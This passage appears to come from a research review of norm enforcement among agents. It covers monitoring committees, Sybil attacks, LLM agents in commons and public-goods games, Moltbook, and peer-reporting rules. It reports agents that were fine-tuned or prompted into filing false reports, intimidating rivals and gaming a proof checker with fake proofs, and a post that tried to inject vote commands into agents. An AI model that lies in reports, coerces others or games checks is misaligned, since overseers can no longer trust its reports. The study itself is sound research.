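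However, the payments reward agreement with the majority, so a monitor with unusual standards earns more by predicting what the others will say than by reporting its own view. This suits the scheme, which treats a violation as something most members would reject, but it does not protect good submissions that most members dislike.

#### Why monitors keep finding violations

Alechina and colleagues assume that even agents that intend to follow the norm sometimes misjudge it. These mistakes give monitors a reason to keep checking when nobody breaks the norm deliberately. If the committee is accurate enough, agents don't gain from deliberate violations, and the system no longer has to leave some submissions unchecked. Galan and Izquierdo found a similar effect in Axelrod's game, where frequent violations kept the enforcers active.

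#### What committees cost

If each monitor is wrong 10% of the time, a committee of ten accepts about 0.015% of bad submissions. It would reject about 0.16% of good ones, because a tie means rejection under the rule Alechina and colleagues use. They put both error rates below 0.05%, which is correct only for bad submissions.

The committee's total effort must also be worth less than the submission, so with ten monitors α must be below 0.1. Alechina and colleagues suggest starting with five monitors and adding five more only if fewer than four agree. This reduces the average committee to fewer than 5.5 members.

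Newcomers may find the scheme expensive. If all ten monitors reject a submission, its author owes them about 90 tokens, and an agent that can't pay that much isn't allowed to submit. At 0.71 tokens per review, an agent that started with nothing would need to review about 127 submissions first. The requirement works like a deposit, since it stops authors from escaping the payment by leaving.

A monitor can go into debt, though, and could then return under a new name to escape it. Alechina and colleagues argue that monitors gain tokens on average, so large debts are very unlikely, and small ones aren't worth the trouble of registering again.

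If all monitors always say "acceptable", none can gain by reading a submission and disagreeing. Alechina and colleagues expect honest monitoring to prevail because most members want the community to uphold its norm. Their argument is weaker here, because a selfish agent may prefer the lazy equilibrium, in which it can post whatever it likes and never has to check anything.

### What still has to be trusted

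The agents can take over most of the administration. Alechina and colleagues describe an algorithm that lets them choose monitors at random without giving anyone a reason to cheat. Every agent can also keep a public record of everyone's tokens. If the number of members changes a lot, the agents can multiply all balances by the same factor, so no central bank has to issue more tokens.

If two agents disagree about a balance, the system stops. No selfish agent gains by lying about balances, but a malicious one could lie to shut the system down. Alechina and colleagues say the agents can use Byzantine agreement, a family of methods for reaching a common record when some participants lie. These methods work if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious, or however many are malicious if the agents have a trusted system of cryptographic keys.

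An owner can undermine the first option with a Sybil attack, adding names until it controls a third of them. Any agent can join by posting a message at a web address, and the others add it automatically. An owner that added 100 names to a system of 1,000 would also receive about 9% of the tokens that authors give away at random, without checking any posts.

Committees are vulnerable for the same reason. Alechina and colleagues calculate that if ten of 500 volunteers collude, the chance of two or more sitting on the same committee of ten is below 1.5%. But an owner who added 250 names to 500 honest volunteers would hold at least half the seats on about a fifth of committees, enough to block any submission those committees reviewed.

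Alechina and colleagues assume digital signatures that reliably identify each agent, and they limit their claims about collusion to the agents and actions in their model. A signature shows which name submitted a post, but not whether two names have the same owner. The site must also be able to hold back a post until a volunteer has checked it, so whoever runs the site can publish a rejected post or suppress an accepted one.

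An authority that certified one identity per owner would not need to judge posts or impose penalties. But it could exclude an agent by refusing to certify it, so members would have to trust it to decide who may join.

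## Language-model agents given sanctions, reputations and votes

A language-model agent acts on the replies of a large language model, whereas the agents described so far follow fixed rules or adjust their conduct to their payoffs. A program describes the situation to the model in words, asks what the agent will do, and carries out the reply. The description, called the prompt, usually covers the rules and the agent's role. The program may also supply a record of earlier rounds and messages from other agents, which form the model's context. The reply depends on all this text and on the model's training, which normally ended before the experiment began.

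A language-model agent need not maximise the payoff described in its prompt. It may share fairly because its training favours fairness, or take too much because it misjudges how fast fish breed. A penalty affects the agent only if it reads about the penalty and responds, whereas in Q-learning a penalty gradually lowers a Q-value. The earlier test of whether an agent gains by acting selfishly still shows what a self-interested agent should do, but it may not predict what a language model will do.

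### Fishing with nothing but talk

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that many later experiments build on. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, learn what everyone caught, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so each agent can catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. In a second version, the agents are shepherds who decide how many sheep to graze on 100 hectares of grass, and in a third they run factories that pollute a river.

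The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3% of its runs. Claude-3 Opus did so in 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%, while the smallest models usually ruined the resource in the first month. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to poor reasoning about long-term effects. Discussion reduced overuse by 21%. Survival also improved when the prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone took too much. The sentence added to the prompt, quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), states how much is too much, so the agents may have benefited more from that number than from the moral argument.

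Piatti and colleagues also tested a greedy newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell to 33.3%, and catches became much less equal. In one run, the newcomer took a lot at first but cut back after the others reasoned with it. The others could only try to persuade it, because they had no way to fine it, exclude it or vote on its share.

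### Paying to reward or punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lets agents sanction one another in a public goods game. Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent receives 20 tokens, joins a group that allows sanctions or one that doesn't, and decides how much to contribute to its group's project. The program multiplies each group's contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among its members.

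Where sanctions are allowed, each member then has another 20 tokens to keep or spend. One token buys a reward that gives another member 1 token, or a punishment that takes 3 away. If all seven agents are in this group and one contributes nothing, that agent ends up 20 − (20 × 1.6)/7, or about 15.4 tokens, better off than if it had contributed everything. If each of the other six spends one token on punishing the free-rider, it loses 18 tokens, more than it gained by not contributing. As in Axelrod's game, though, each of the six would save a token by leaving the punishment to others.

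The agents can't talk, and the program relabels them every round, so they can't recognise an earlier offender. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared four conventional models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
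| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The conventional models (the first four rows) raised their contributions to a high level and kept them there. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini's contributions fell to zero, and its stated reason was that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. Contributions from o3-mini at its low and medium settings stayed near a fixed amount, while o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting switched between cooperating and free-riding.

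These models also differ in their training, so reasoning may not explain the difference. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, although the high setting and o1-preview each had only one run. The experiments date from early 2025, and developers have since released several generations of models.

The results also provide little evidence about deterrence. In the 2006 experiment on which the game is based, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded. All the language models used rewards more than punishments, and GPT-4o cooperated with almost no punishment. Agents using o3-mini's high setting had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards and earned only 37 tokens per round, compared with the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment can explain the shortfall, since each punishment removes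 four tokens from the group, one from the punisher and three from the target.

### Reputations written in words

Letting agents remember one another had a much clearer effect. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 agents that met in pairs. Some had instructions to care about the group and others about themselves. After a meeting, each agent wrote an assessment of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and an assessment of how it thought others saw it. It could gossip about the partner, and it decided whether to stay in contact. Agents that heard the gossip revised their own assessments. The language model made all these judgements, with no formula for the scores.

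Ren and colleagues used three settings: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary scheme to save energy, and an investment game in which the agent that receives the money can break its promise to share the proceeds. They then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table gives the cooperation rate over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| What the agents could do | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy scheme | Investment |
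|---|---|---|---|
| Keep reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Keep reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The agents in the last row still remembered past events, so memory without explicit assessments wasn't enough. With reputations, cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut their links to agents that cheated. Cutting links would not protect a common pool, but reputations also raised participation in the energy scheme, where everyone benefits from lower demand whether or not they take part.

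But the reputation prompts could have encouraged an agent to behave well just by asking how others see it, even if nobody acted on the scores. None of the four versions separates this effect from that of the information the prompts supplied. The main results also come from a single small model, GPT-4o mini, although Ren and colleagues ran further checks with three others.

Gossip added only two to four percentage points, perhaps because 20 agents that meet repeatedly can learn most of what they need from experience. It might not help a larger population much either, since about 90% of the gossip in the energy scheme was positive and an agent would hear few warnings.

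### Electing a leader

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents elect a leader before each harvest in a version of GovSim. Four candidates propose plans for managing the lake, the other agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes wins. All agents see the winning plan but still decide privately how much to catch. Only the leader sees the true catches, and then reports on them to the group.

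Each candidate has one of four personalities. Altruistic candidates put the group's reward first, even at their own expense, and prosocial ones also aim for a good group outcome. Individualistic candidates pursue their own reward, and competitive ones also try to reduce everyone else's. The voters have neutral instructions. Faulkner and colleagues compared elections with a single permanent leader and with no leader. These are the results for eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful:

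| Leadership | Cycles survived (of 6) | Runs that reached the end | Group's total catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 0% | 118 |
| Permanent, competitive | 1.1 | 0% | 101 |
| Permanent, individualistic | 3.2 | 40% | 165 |
| Permanent, altruistic | 5.2 | 80% | 182 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 5.8 | 90% | 221 |
| Elected | 4.5 | 63% | 179 |

Across all the models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), groups with elections survived more than twice as long as groups without leaders, and about 35% longer than groups with permanent leaders. In the table, however, groups with a permanent prosocial leader did better than groups with elections. The advantage of elections is that nobody has to know in advance which candidate will lead well. Voters mostly chose prosocial and altruistic candidates, and competitive candidates often received no votes.

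Part of the improvement may come from the candidates' own restraint. In each group of eight, four agents were candidates, and in some groups three of those four were altruistic or prosocial. These candidates took only three or four units each when about six would have been sustainable, which left more fish for the rest. The groups without leaders had only neutral agents.

This explanation is weaker for the groups of 20, where only four agents were candidates. With GPT-4.1, these groups survived 5.6 cycles on average with elections but only one cycle without leaders, so the neutral voters must have shown restraint too. Elections were less reliable when the prompts allowed deception. In GPT-4o groups whose candidates were mostly selfish, the rate of survival to the end fell from 50% to 10%.

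### Voting on binding laws

The laws in Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) bind everyone, unlike an elected plan, which is only advice. Five agents share a GovSim lake and write laws as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or remove a member. A checker tries out each proposal on a copy of the fishery and shows the voters the immediate effects. If a majority approves, the program enforces the law in every later round.

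Each agent needs 7 units per round. An agent that falls short must use its savings, and if these run out, it starves and leaves the game. Rehm tested eight models in three fisheries, with five runs each. A run counted as a success if it lasted 12 rounds and no agent starved, even if the agents had voted one out.

| Fishery | Sustainable catch per round (five agents need 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
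|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Declining | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too poor for five | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the abundant fishery is promising but uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons. The newer models may also have needed laws less than the 2024 models would have. Even without laws, 72.5% of the abundant runs lasted all 12 rounds with at least one agent still fishing. The best model in Piatti and colleagues' tests reached 53.3%, though the prompts differed and those tests included the harder pasture and pollution versions.

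In the poorest fishery, a full lake could sustain four agents, who together need exactly 28 units. The agents often proposed laws to remove members, but when the checker named the agents who would go, only 1.6% of these laws passed across the three fisheries. Limits on catches passed 35.4% of the time. Many removal proposals also went further than necessary. In the poorest fishery, 91 of the 118 proposals that named someone to remove would have removed at least two agents at once, and only one of those 91 passed.

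Rehm then put versions of one removal law to about 2,400 separate votes. The law passed 8.3% of the time when the checker named an agent that the law would remove immediately, and 54.7% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis, so the checker named no one. Two-thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they hadn't simply missed the clause. Whoever designs the ballot can therefore influence the result, and so can whoever drafts a law to delay its harmful effects.

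One sentence in the prompt could affect behaviour even more. In the poorest fishery, 34% of agents accepted their own removal when the prompt had no added sentence. A reminder of their duty to the community raised this to 91%, and an instruction to act in their own interest cut it to 2.5%. An owner could therefore easily make an agent far more selfish.

These votes are more about sacrifice than punishment. When Rehm told agents that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points. The law they voted on met none of those conditions, so the test doesn't show how the agents would treat a proven offender.

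Rehm also tested three ways to raise the success rate in the poorest fishery. Letting one agent enact laws alone raised it from 2.5% to 15%, which was not statistically significant. A treasury that started with 100 units raised it to 27.5%, mostly because agents shared the reserve instead of removing anyone. Extended reasoning also raised it to 27.5%, but every success involved removing members. Reasoning helped here, unlike in the public goods game. Rehm's comparison is cleaner because it switched reasoning on and off in the same models, but it measured group survival rather than whether agents gave up private gains.

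There is still little evidence on voting. Rehm describes two earlier systems, NomicLaw and Democracy-in-Silico, in which the agents' votes had no enforced consequences. The results on binding laws therefore come largely from one simulated fishery with five agents, where a program enforced every law.

### Agents and their owners on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), agents register with a software key and can link their accounts to a human operator. They post, comment, and upvote or downvote one another's contributions, and each has a reputation score called karma. Unlike the votes in Carr and colleagues' pool, these votes don't allocate a shared resource.

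It is often unclear whether an agent or its owner was responsible for a post. Owners write the instructions that give agents their personalities and can tell them to post at any time. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's finding that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that a security flaw also let people post directly as any agent.

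Li used the timing of posts to separate agents acting by themselves from those prompted by people. Agents on OpenClaw, the software that most of this research concerns, wake at regular intervals of four hours or more, whereas people prompt them irregularly. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to suggest that the agent was acting by itself, and 54.8% irregularly enough to suggest human involvement. The rest were unclear. Timing is imperfect evidence, because an owner can schedule posts at regular intervals. Li found that none of six widely reported episodes, including the founding of a religion and threats against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

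### Corrections and votes on Moltbook

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) looked for signs that agents correct one another. They searched 39,026 posts for words that might prompt another agent to act, such as "run", "must" or "how to", and found them in 18.4%. Replies to these posts were more likely than replies to other posts to contain warnings. But most replies were neutral, and agreement was more common than warning.

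This is weak evidence of enforcement. The keyword test would classify a harmless recipe as a risky instruction, and Manik and Wang could not tell whether a warning changed what any agent did. They also treated every comment as an agent's own work, but people may have written or prompted some of the warnings.

The votes did little to discourage harmful posts. *Form Without Function* (2026) identifies ten accounts that produced 141,258 toxic, manipulative or malicious posts and comments, about a fifth of all such material on the site. The ten accounts received only 218 downvotes. They also received 80,291 upvotes, less than one per harmful item, so the votes didn't reward this material heavily.

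*Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that posts matching its search terms for cryptocurrency had an average score of 34, compared with 96 for other posts. This is weak evidence that voters resisted financial manipulation, because the search terms included part of Moltbook's own name and so caught many unrelated posts. A few very popular posts could also account for much of the difference, since a study cited by Li found that upvotes on the site were extremely unequal.

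Some users tried to manipulate the votes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes a post that urged readers to cast three upvotes immediately and supplied a command that would cast them with the readers' own credentials. This could not work on a simulated voter in Carr and colleagues' pool, but a language-model agent might treat the post as an instruction. Votes may also influence what agents write, since *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence that agents shift towards the kinds of posts that attract upvotes. If manipulators can obtain upvotes, other agents may learn to imitate them.

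Human owners were behind some of the worst abuse. On 31 January, two apparent spam campaigns produced 7,179 hostile or deceptive posts, which *When Agents Talk* attributes to people posting through automated programs. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments in the data, often within a second of one another. Their share fell to 0.5% after Moltbook's operators intervened, so the site's central authority stopped them, not the votes or warnings of other agents.

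## Language-model agents that report one another

An agent on Moltbook that objected to a harmful post could only reply to it or vote it down. A platform could instead let agents report rule-breakers, which it would then remove. But competing agents also have a reason to report rivals that have done nothing wrong. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) noted that peers in file sharing may likewise lie about one another to raise their own reputations or lower their opponents'. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested whether language-model agents file such false reports, and how a platform could handle reports if they do.

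### Three competitions

The agents competed in three simulated settings, for up to 15 rounds each:

- **Marketing.** Each agent posts an advertisement for its own product. In every round, 64 simulated users each choose one favourite post or none, and an agent earns a point each time a user chooses its post. The norms forbid deception, discrimination and similar abuses.
- **Chatbots.** Agents meet in random pairs and answer the same request, and five simulated users pick the better answer. The norms forbid harmful, deceptive or inaccurate answers.
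- **Fishery.** Agents share a lake adapted from Piatti and colleagues' simulation, and each may take up to 100 fish per round. The norms call for sustainable fishing and honesty about catches.

The marketing and chatbot runs had 16 to 64 agents and the fishery had 4 to 20. Half the agents in each population were compliant. In any round, an agent could report any number of others, once each, with a written reason. An agent lost nothing by filing a report, and the only penalty for a reported agent was removal for the rest of the run.

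Removing an agent usually benefits the others. In the marketing contest, 64 agents can earn at most 1 point each per round on average, but if half of them go, the rest can earn 2. In the fishery, the lake's growth per round depends on how many fish the agents leave:

growth = 0.3 × fish left × (1 − fish left / 3,000)

The fish stock grows fastest, by 225 fish per round, when 1,500 are left. Twenty agents can therefore take about 11 fish each per round without shrinking the stock. If only two agents remained, each could take the maximum of 100 every round without exhausting it.

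Unlike in Axelrod's game, punishing another agent takes nothing from the punisher and removes a competitor, so a designer has to worry about too many accusations as well as too few.

### Where the non-compliant agents came from

Ye and Steinhardt created non-compliant agents in two ways. The first was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on bad advice and insecure computer code, neither of which involved reporting. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. These agents broke the norms in all three settings.

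The second way was to give a model aggressive instructions. One version told agents to win at any cost but did not mention reports. Another hinted that they could use the platform's rules to get rid of competitors, and a third told them outright to file reports for that purpose. The compliant agents in these runs were told to follow the norms and report violations.

### When every report removes its target

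Under the simplest rule, the platform removes every agent that anyone reports. The fine-tuned agents filed mostly false reports in the marketing and chatbot contests, and the platform removed compliant agents nearly as fast as non-compliant ones. Nobody had trained or told the fine-tuned agents to misuse reports.

The agents' written reasoning shows that at least some of them reported others to gain an advantage. One marketing agent decided to report another because the other's post about a speaker might attract customers. Ye and Steinhardt had a language model look for such reasoning in 896 marketing transcripts, and it found far more among the non-compliant fine-tuned agents than among the compliant ones. The true rate could be higher, since agents may not write down their motives.

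In the fishery, the fine-tuned agents filed mostly accurate reports, so the simplest rule removed non-compliant agents faster and kept more of the compliant ones. A likely reason for this accuracy is that every agent in the fishery can see how much the others caught, so an agent that wants to report somebody can easily find a real offender. A marketing agent sees only the most popular posts and must judge whether their claims are deceptive.

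Agents in the fishery no longer reported accurately when they were told to win at any cost. They filed so many false reports that they eliminated most of the population, and the fishery collapsed within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt found similar results for fine-tuned agents when they used another model, GPT-OSS-120B. More fine-tuning led to more false reports. The agents filed no reports after 1,000 training examples, but the number of false reports rose between 10,000 and 20,000 examples. Neither the number of competitors nor the number of rival posts each agent saw made a clear difference, so these agents did not seem to adjust their false reports to the strength of the competition.

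Few agents filed reports in early trials, so Ye and Steinhardt added a reminder to think about both improving one's rank and whether to report the last opponent. Mentioning the two together could have encouraged agents to connect them, which makes the chatbot result less clear-cut. However, they describe this reminder only for the chatbots, and false reports were also common in the marketing contest.

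Some fine-tuned agents also used private messages to intimidate competitors or ask others to report a third agent in the marketing contest, and to threaten to report competitors as leverage in the fishery. Such threats can also keep true complaints out of the record. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2011) models a pizza seller that threatens to refuse future orders from customers who complain. In its example, customers may stay silent about some late deliveries, and up to 10% of the recorded reports can be wrong.

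### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules. *Naive* is the rule that removes every reported agent.

Under *Checked*, a small language model acts as a verifier. It reads the accused agent's public actions from the last three rounds and the reporter's reason, then gives a score of 1 for a clear violation, 0.5 if it is uncertain and 0 for no violation. The platform removes the agent only if the score is 1. A false reporter loses nothing and can try again in the next round. If the verifier wrongly confirms 10% of false reports and its verdicts are independent, an innocent agent that a rival reports 14 times has a 77% chance of removal.

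*Backfire* adds a penalty for false reports. If the verifier rejects a report, the platform removes the reporter. This stops repeated attempts but punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a deliberate lie.

*RepVote* keeps a record of how reliable each reporter has been:

reputation = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + false reports)

A new agent therefore starts at 2/3. *MiniRep* (2026), a paper on debates between agents, traces this type of score to Jøsang and Ismail (2002).

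Agents in RepVote file reports instead of casting ballots. For each report, the platform adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused agent. Once that score reaches 2/3, the verifier checks the accused. The platform then updates the record of everyone who contributed to the score and resets the score to zero. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, as are two from agents with reputations of 1/3.

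*EscRepVote* makes each false report count more than the one before:

reputation = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + number of false reports))

The first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. The multiplier of 3 is the penalty factor. Ye and Steinhardt used that value in their main experiments and tested 1, 5 and 7 separately.

Under either rule, the platform removes an agent only if the verifier confirms a violation, so reputation doesn't decide guilt. A poor reputation makes it harder for a reporter to start a check, which saves verification work and gives the reporter fewer chances to benefit from the verifier's mistakes.

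### A reporter that is right half the time

The table compares the two rules for an agent that has filed 10 valid reports and 10 false ones. It also includes an intermediate version in which every false report counts three times as much as a valid one, without escalation.

| Penalty for false reports | Calculation | Reputation | Reports needed for a check | Reputation in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
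| Equal weight (RepVote) | 12/23 | 0.52 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Fixed, three times the weight | 12/43 | 0.28 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Escalating (EscRepVote) | 12/178 | 0.07 | 10 | 0 |

The figures in the fourth column apply if all the reports come from agents with this reputation. Those in the last column apply if the agent keeps filing equal numbers of valid and false reports.

Ye and Steinhardt designed the escalation to prevent "reputation laundering", in which an agent files accurate reports to make up for its false ones. To keep a reputation of at least 2/3 under RepVote, an agent needs only two valid reports for every false one. With the fixed triple penalty it needs six. With escalation, the number of valid reports it needs is

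3 × false reports × (false reports + 1)

Under escalation, an agent needs 6 valid reports to offset one false report, 18 to offset two and 330 to offset ten. An agent that files 300 reports in all can therefore include 100 false ones under RepVote, 42 under the fixed penalty and 9 under escalation.

Escalation doesn't completely remove the opportunity to misuse reports. An agent can file accurate reports first and save false ones for when a rival's removal would benefit it most, though each false report still has to get past the verifier.

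### How the rules scored

Ye and Steinhardt compared the rules by the share of violators each one removed and the share of compliant agents it removed by mistake. They counted an agent as a violator if it broke a norm at least once during the run. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. Each figure is an average of eight runs.

| Setting and type of non-compliant agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
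|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing, told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
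| Chatbots, given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishery, given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

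EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 cases, and its lowest score was 1.77. Backfire came first in five cases, compared with four for EscRepVote, but it had the worst result in the table, 0.72 with the fine-tuned chatbots.

Backfire's results vary so much because it removes agents for filing false reports. Agents told to misuse reports file many false ones, so Backfire removes them. But it also removes compliant agents that make a mistake or whose accurate reports the verifier wrongly rejects. Under EscRepVote, a false report only reduces the reporter's influence, and the platform removes a violator only after others have reported it. This can be slower, but it removes fewer compliant agents. Among marketing agents told to win, the two rules had removed about the same share of violators by the end, but Backfire had removed roughly twice the share of compliant agents.

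RepVote ranked first only in the fishery with fine-tuned agents, where it scored 7.65 and EscRepVote scored 4.47. Those agents filed mostly accurate reports, so RepVote's milder penalties may have preserved useful evidence. But the gap could also be chance. Ye and Steinhardt tested other penalty factors with four runs per setting, and a factor of 5 scored 8.93 in the same fishery, even though it penalises false reports more heavily than a factor of 3.

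Other scores changed too. With the factor kept at 3, EscRepVote scored 3.40 over four runs with fine-tuned marketing agents and 2.76 over eight. Its consistency across the table is therefore better evidence than any narrow win.

The score also doesn't show how many violators a rule leaves active. Suppose one rule removes 60% of violators and 10% of compliant agents, while another removes 6% and 1%. Both score 6, although the second leaves 94% of violators active. A platform would need to know both percentages before choosing a rule.

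The labels are also approximate, since a language model, GPT-5-mini, decided which agents had broken a norm. It agreed with a more capable judge on 81% to 89% of the agents, depending on the setting, and missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that the other judge found.

### What verification costs

Every check uses computing power, so Ye and Steinhardt chose a very small model as the verifier and measured how much text it processed in each run. EscRepVote needed less than Checked in eight of the 12 cases, Backfire in nine and RepVote in five.

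EscRepVote's cost ranged from 0.63 to 1.71 times that of Checked and was higher in three of the four fishery cases, even though EscRepVote filters out unreliable reports. One possible explanation is that it removes fewer agents by mistake, so more agents stay in the run and continue to file reports.

The platform supplies the resources for verification, and the agents' rewards don't reflect their use. In Pitt and colleagues' testbed, by contrast, monitoring drew on the common pool and could deplete it. The fishery results therefore can't show whether verification would save enough fish to justify the resources it uses.

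### Honest reporters that make mistakes

Escalation penalises honest mistakes in the same way as lies. Take an agent that always tries to report accurately and is right 90% of the time:

| Reports filed | False reports | RepVote | Fixed triple penalty | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

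After 100 reports under EscRepVote, this agent has barely more influence than a newcomer whose only report was false. That newcomer has a reputation of 0.33, while a newcomer that has never reported anyone has 0.67. The platform would give an untested agent almost twice as much influence as one with 90 confirmed reports.

Ye and Steinhardt's proof that escalation defeats laundering also shows that the reputation of any agent with a constant rate of false reports above zero eventually approaches zero. This includes an honest agent that makes occasional mistakes, though its reputation falls more slowly than an abuser's. The fixed triple penalty does better here because the honest agent's reputation settles at 0.75, which still lets it trigger a check by itself, while the reputation of an agent that is right half the time settles at 0.25.

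*Perceptions and Truth* (2013), a theoretical paper on combining users' reports, finds that reputable users should have more weight only if their observations are also more accurate. RepVote comes close to this standard because it measures the accuracy of reports, not general good conduct. Under escalation, however, the number of past errors gradually matters more than accuracy.

The verifier can add errors of its own. Because only a score of 1 makes a report valid, an accurate report about a borderline offence may count as false. Agents that report the most subtle violations would then lose influence fastest.

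The platform doesn't remove an honest reporter for its mistakes, so the reporter loses only influence. This harms the platform, which gradually ignores the agents that report most. Fifteen rounds are probably too few for most honest agents to lose that much influence, so the experiments provide little evidence about a platform that runs for months.

A designer could let old mistakes fade. One of the scoring methods that *MiniRep* uses for comparison does this:

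new score = 0.85 × old score + 0.15 × latest result

If a valid report counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the score of an agent that is right 90% of the time averages about 0.9 however long it stays. But a dishonest agent's score recovers just as easily as an honest one's. A false report lowers it from 1 to 0.85, and ten accurate reports raise it to 0.97. Lewis and Ekárt's pardons for agents that take too much from a pool involve the same compromise.

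Platforms for human users can also consider why somebody filed a false report. Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, covers people who repeatedly send platforms unfounded notices. The factors it lists are the number of such notices, their share of the total, the gravity of the misuse and, where possible, the person's intention. EscRepVote uses the first two. Adding intention would be difficult, although a platform that can see the agents' written reasoning could sometimes find it there.

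### Penalties that agents cannot see

Ye and Steinhardt write that reputation deters abuse, but their agents have little chance to notice its effects. Each round, the agents see a list of removed agents, but they don't see their own reputations or whether the verifier accepted their reports. An agent whose reports have stopped having any effect has no direct way to find out why.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain. The protocol separates deterrence, which works only on agents or owners that respond to penalties, from containment, which limits the harm done by agents that don't. Because some agents may keep no memory between sessions, the protocol backs its warnings with technical limits on what an agent can do. It also lets agents and their owners look up their current penalties.

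By this distinction, the reputation rules in the experiments mostly contain false reporters rather than deter them. Showing agents their scores might make some of them more careful, but it would also let a dishonest agent see when it had built up enough credibility for another false report.

### Who enforces the norms

The agents supply the evidence, and the platform sets the norms, keeps the reputations, runs the verifier and removes agents. The agents can't vote on any of this or overrule a verdict, so the platform is a central enforcer, although it acts only after somebody reports a violation. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues for a similar division of labour, in which any agent that can blow the whistle needs an institution, agent or person alongside it to uphold the norms.

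In the Google DeepMind study *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026), 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems in a shared environment whose rules forbade cheating. After they had solved 37 honestly, one agent found a way to make the automatic checker accept fake proofs. The method spread in about 27 minutes, and agents used it to claim solutions to the other 34 problems.

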